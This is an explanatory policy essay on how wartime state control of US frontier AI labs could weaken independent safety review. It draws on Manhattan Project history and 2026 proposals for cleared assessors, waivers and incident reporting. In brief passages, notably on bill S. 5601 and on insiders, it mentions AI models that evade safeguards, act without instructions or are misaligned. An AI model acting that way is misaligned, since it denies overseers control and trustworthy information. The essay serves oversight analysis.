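Some kinds of adoption are much faster than that. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that up to two million people a week were using its AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department before, according to MeriTalk. Most of that is probably office work. Hacking is more worrying, because an intelligence agency could use a model that finds software flaws to attack an enemy's networks almost at once. AI could therefore affect cyber operations quickly,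 but ships and aircraft much more slowly.

Officials would act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. Even while the United States was at peace with China, Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". If The Cipher Brief is right that fast adoption matters most, the pressure would be to cut the tests between buying a model and using it. The state might then cut military testing, as Hegseth did with his 30-day target, while leaving the laboratories alone.

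### Would the state take over the laboratories?

Aschenbrenner expects a government AI project in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubts the government would need to own the companies, and thinks the arrangement would probably resemble the government's contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thinks companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command such powerful AI.

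He also argues that competing companies might race through the most dangerous stage, whereas a single project with a secure lead could use some of that lead to take precautions. He admits he is not confident that a government would manage this well. But if he is right, state control could improve safety even as it removed outsiders.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at all mental tasks, MeriTalk reported. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which suppliers must fill before all others. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* objected that the passage read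 like a late insertion, since neither AGI nor a Manhattan Project seemed to come up anywhere else in the report's 800 pages. A recommendation with so little analysis behind it is weak evidence of what Congress would do.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) say it is too soon to judge whether governments should own or sponsor the pursuit of AGI, though their paper is sometimes grouped with these proposals. They want the government to have a defensive "base camp" for finding out what enemies could do with the most advanced models. Its staff would sometimes have to build dangerous models on purpose, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens, and the government would have to regulate the safety of that work too. Companies would do most of the work in partnership with the state, because Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions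 matching private money and staff.

Other analysts expect "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay in private hands while the government gradually gains control. The government might start by requiring reports, then post officials inside the laboratories, limit who may buy a model, and finally require its approval for large training runs. These analysts consider a full takeover unlikely because the companies are enormous and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business.

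The events of June 2026 fit soft nationalization better than a merger, and they happened without a war between AI powers. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department cancelled its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. While the controls were in force, members of both parties demanded to know their legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued.

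A war with China would probably push the government further along this path. Officials could classify the military versions of a model and whatever their own testers learned, and guard the weights closely. Companies could still sell other versions to the public. The merger Aschenbrenner describes remains possible, and his dates have not passed, but a state could get most of the same control without it.

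### How 2026 differs from 1942

The Manhattan Project is a popular comparison partly because it kept so much secret, but most of the conditions that made that secrecy possible no longer exist.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Effect on review in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxpayers paid for almost everything | Private investors pay for most of it | Companies can bargain over conditions |
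| Developers | One American programme | Several competing companies | One company may find a fault that another has hidden |
| Users | None | Many millions | Faults show up in ordinary use |
| Methods | Physicists had stopped publishing | Years of papers and many downloadable models | Outsiders can study similar systems without permission |
| Outside testers | None | Non-profits and allied government institutes | People abroad may still be able to test and publish |

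Some of these advantages would shrink in a war over Taiwan. Computing power is the easiest thing for a government to take. The same commission found in its 2026 report that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). If shipments from Taiwan stopped, an American president could much more easily show the scarcity that the Defense Production Act requires to control a civilian market.

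Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban private development without requiring a takeover, though she adds that the idea's feasibility is disputed. Universities and non-profit testers would have to compete for the remaining computing power.

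Independent review by allies may not be dependable either. American officials stopped sharing much of their atomic research with Britain in early 1943, and Churchill had to negotiate its return through the Quebec Agreement that August. Congress cut Britain off again in 1946. Zelikow and colleagues want to build on the partnership between the American and British testing institutes, and Aschenbrenner wants a new Quebec Agreement. Either arrangement would need to specify what happens to allied testers' access when the two governments fall out.

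A government can also weaken independent review by hiring the reviewers. Gregory Breit, who organized the physicists' voluntary censorship in 1940, was working on bomb research by 1942, though he resigned that spring because he thought security was too loose. Few people today know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a government running its own AI project would want to hire them. The BRIDGE AI Act, a bill before the House, would bring specialists from universities, research centres and companies into CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. In a war, hiring model testers into a state project would strengthen its internal review but leave fewer people to review it independently.

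Requiring security clearances would limit that recruitment, excluding some of the best reviewers as well as some of the best developers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and notes that a background check can take months or years.

### Would outside reviewers lose access?

Independent reviewers would probably lose access to unreleased American models, because developers grant almost all of that access voluntarily. Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on developers' consent, and an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model instead of 30, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A company with a classified contract could stop inviting METR to evaluate its models without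 breaking any rule. Illinois is a rare exception because it requires yearly audits, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state.

Governments can keep AI models secure without excluding testers altogether. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND Corporation study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the weights. For many tests, the tester only has to send the model questions and read the answers. But a rival who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model, and Nevo knows of no reliable defence against this once a model is online. A government worried about copying would therefore have reason to limit questions as well as access to the weights.

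During a war, anyone with an account could still test models on public sale, as GAO did with four chatbots, and people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded. The danger is that the most capable models would never go on sale, and outsiders would be testing systems a generation behind those in military use.

### Would insiders find the faults?

A state project would not necessarily have worse safety than the present arrangement. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, gave a US national project and today's lightly regulated market the same "high" rating for the risk of losing control over AI. They rated the national project better on misuse, because fewer people would have the models, and worse on war and on the danger of a permanent authoritarian government. They list the ability to impose safeguards centrally as one of its advantages.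 These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they weaken the claim that state control must make matters worse.

Officials would set the number of reviewers and could cut it as quickly as Hegseth cut the operational test office. In a state project, reviewers would also work for the model's owner and main customer, unlike METR's staff today, who have a separate employer.

A misaligned model could threaten the people who built it, so they would have a motive to look for misalignment, just as the Manhattan Project's scientists had a motive to look for dangers to themselves. But they would have difficulty proving the danger, because nobody can calculate a safety margin for an AI system as physicists did for the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders who have ambiguous alignment tests, a proposal to delay the next training run by three months,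 and new intelligence that China has stolen the weights. An insider who asked for the delay would have only a suspicion of misalignment to justify it, even though the threat from China was definite.

Outsiders also notice different things, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge and METR's employee did at Anthropic. Without such visitors, a secret project would probably take longer to find some faults.

It would still find some faults, and a known fault that leaders ignore may be more dangerous than an undiscovered one. At the Trinity test, the Army knew about the fallout and kept quiet. The history suggests that reviewers would find somewhat fewer faults and that leaders would be freer to ignore those that mainly harmed other people. This is a narrower conclusion than the argument's last step.

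### What would survive?

Independent evaluation would probably survive as a government activity. The NSA and the national laboratories would keep testing models for hacking and weapons skills, since the military needs to know what its own and its enemy's systems can do. Their staff would be independent of the companies, but not of the government that wanted the models. Tests of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything dangerous would be easier to drop, because no agency has as obvious a need for them.

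Publication looks like the most fragile part of independent review. Companies would still have commercial reasons to describe the products they sell, and California's law would still require them to publish safety plans, though with sensitive details removed. They would therefore probably keep publishing system cards for public models, with less detail, but not for military versions. Academics could keep publishing research on open-weight models under First Amendment protection.

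**Outside access** would depend on whether a system was a commercial product or secret. Journalists, academics and GAO could keep testing anything on sale. The European Union could still demand evaluations of a model sold in Europe, although an American company under government pressure might withdraw it from that market. Visits like METR's would continue only if someone in authority still wanted them.

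**Whistleblowers** have weak protection even now. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former staff and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses or serious dangers. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Classification would make whistleblowing much harder. People with clearances can take concerns about classified information to authorized recipients, such as an inspector general, but may commit a crime by taking them to a newspaper.

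Wartime security officers also tend to see dissenters as spies. When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos in 1944, he learned that security officials had a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He answered the accusations but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. AI companies do have a spying problem. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that Senator Jim Banks, who wants closer controls on laboratory staff, cited a former Google engineer's conviction in January for stealing AI secrets. But monitoring that catches an engineer copying files for China will also catch one copying test results for Congress, so a government that tightens monitoring needs to protect a lawful way for staff to complain.

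### Protections inside a secret programme

Reformers have proposed several ways to preserve independent review during a war. Most would have to be in place before the war began, because a government has little time to build new institutions in a crisis. The Senate set up the Truman Committee nine months before Pearl Harbor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using outside assessors with security clearances. It objects that under the June order the NSA both writes the standard and judges the results, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.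 The precedent is FedRAMP, the federal scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a provider and government agencies make the decision.

Classification would not stop these assessors, but an impatient Pentagon could, because it would choose and pay them. A similar arrangement failed in 2025, when Hegseth ended contractor support for the operational test office, to which the Institute for Defense Analyses had long supplied analysts. The plan would be safer if Congress paid the assessors directly and received their reports.

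Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a state AI project would be a good idea, but sets out seven safety features for one. Staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute doubled every four months, OpenAI's rule would require tests every four months and Google DeepMind's about every ten.

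For emergencies she points to CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help defeat compartmentalization, because a warning could skip the layers of managers between a test team and the top.

Sending a message quickly does not guarantee an answer. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publicly offering surrender terms. The petition passed through Compton and Groves, reached the war secretary's office on 1 August, and apparently never got to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a channel that must resolve complaints, with a representative to speak for staff who want to stay anonymous.

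She would also have Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or stop major steps, such as training a new model. An early nuclear example shows why its powers should be set by law. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed a company to build a reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its own safety committee, and kept the committee's report private. The next year Congress made the committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor licences. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. A board created by law could resist project managers in a hurry, but probably not a president and Congress who both wanted to go ahead.

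Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. They would already know the systems, which would help in a crisis that moved too fast for outsiders to learn them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and rotates them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. But Army officers overruled the on-site inspectors at the Lockland engine factory, so an embedded evaluator also needs someone outside the building to report to. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company or government can still end it.

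### Protections in law

Statutory duties are the hardest for officials to drop. The 1938 drug law, for example, lasted through the Second World War. But a duty can remain in law without enough staff to carry it out, as the operational test office shows, so a useful law would also set a minimum budget or number of reviewers.

Several drafts are available. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published one in June 2026 that would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting a related bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

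Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections, and an exit poll suggested that AI mattered to many voters. Neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a new law would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Time-limited, logged waivers would suit cases where a check has to be set aside. An official would sign each waiver, state the reason and an end date, and send a copy to a committee of Congress, even if the public could not see it until later. This would guard against a shortcut staying in use after its emergency ends, as the refuelling equipment on Britain's Nimrods did. Covert operations provide a precedent for keeping such records under secrecy and time pressure. Since 1991, American presidents have had to authorize them in a written finding and notify congressional leaders.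 In an emergency, the finding can be written up to 48 hours after the decision. An end date is useful only if renewing the waiver takes some effort. Congress removed that safeguard from medical emergency declarations in 2013.

Conditional authorization would let the military use an insufficiently tested model for one purpose, while someone collected the results and could withdraw permission. The FDA's emergency use authorization is the obvious precedent, and it has handled pressure for speed fairly well, as it did with freeze-dried plasma. It would need two changes for AI. Permission should lapse with each major version, because developers replace models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after authorization. The authorization would also have to require a proper comparison of results with and without the model, which was missing from the emergency use of peramivir. The largest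 obstacle is that no AI regulator has the FDA's independence or staff.

Of the proposals for military AI, incident reporting to Congress has gone furthest. Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced a bill, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Congress might not hear about a stolen model until ten days after the company discovered the theft.

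Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that suppliers would also have to disclose when models had evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour, and would certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Congress would regularly get evidence about misalignment from the people most likely to see it, without any of it becoming public, so classification would disrupt this reporting less than it would disrupt system cards.

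S. 5601 grew out of a bill Gillibrand introduced in June, which applied to any company supplying the Pentagon with a frontier model, regardless of contract size (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). S. 5601 is narrower. It regulates suppliers rather than the military's use of their products, and it would not have required anyone to report the strike on the Minab school or the false warning about the Chinese ship. A House subcommittee's draft, described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would come closer to covering such incidents by letting military and contractor staff report AI systems that cause harm or work outside approved limits. A separate House bill would make developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days and make the department tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to Gladewater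 Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

Reports to Congress have a strong precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a joint committee and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", including about secret matters. The committee had real power for thirty years, but it also became one of nuclear energy's keenest promoters. Informed legislators may end up as enthusiastic as the agency they watch, and S. 5601 would inform them without giving them power to stop a model's use. Voluntary guidance would do even less. An amendment to the annual defense bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), covers similar security risks but does not require companies to adopt any of the measures it recommends. S. 5601 was still a bill at the time of the autumn reports. Unless Congress passes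 it or adds it to other legislation before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
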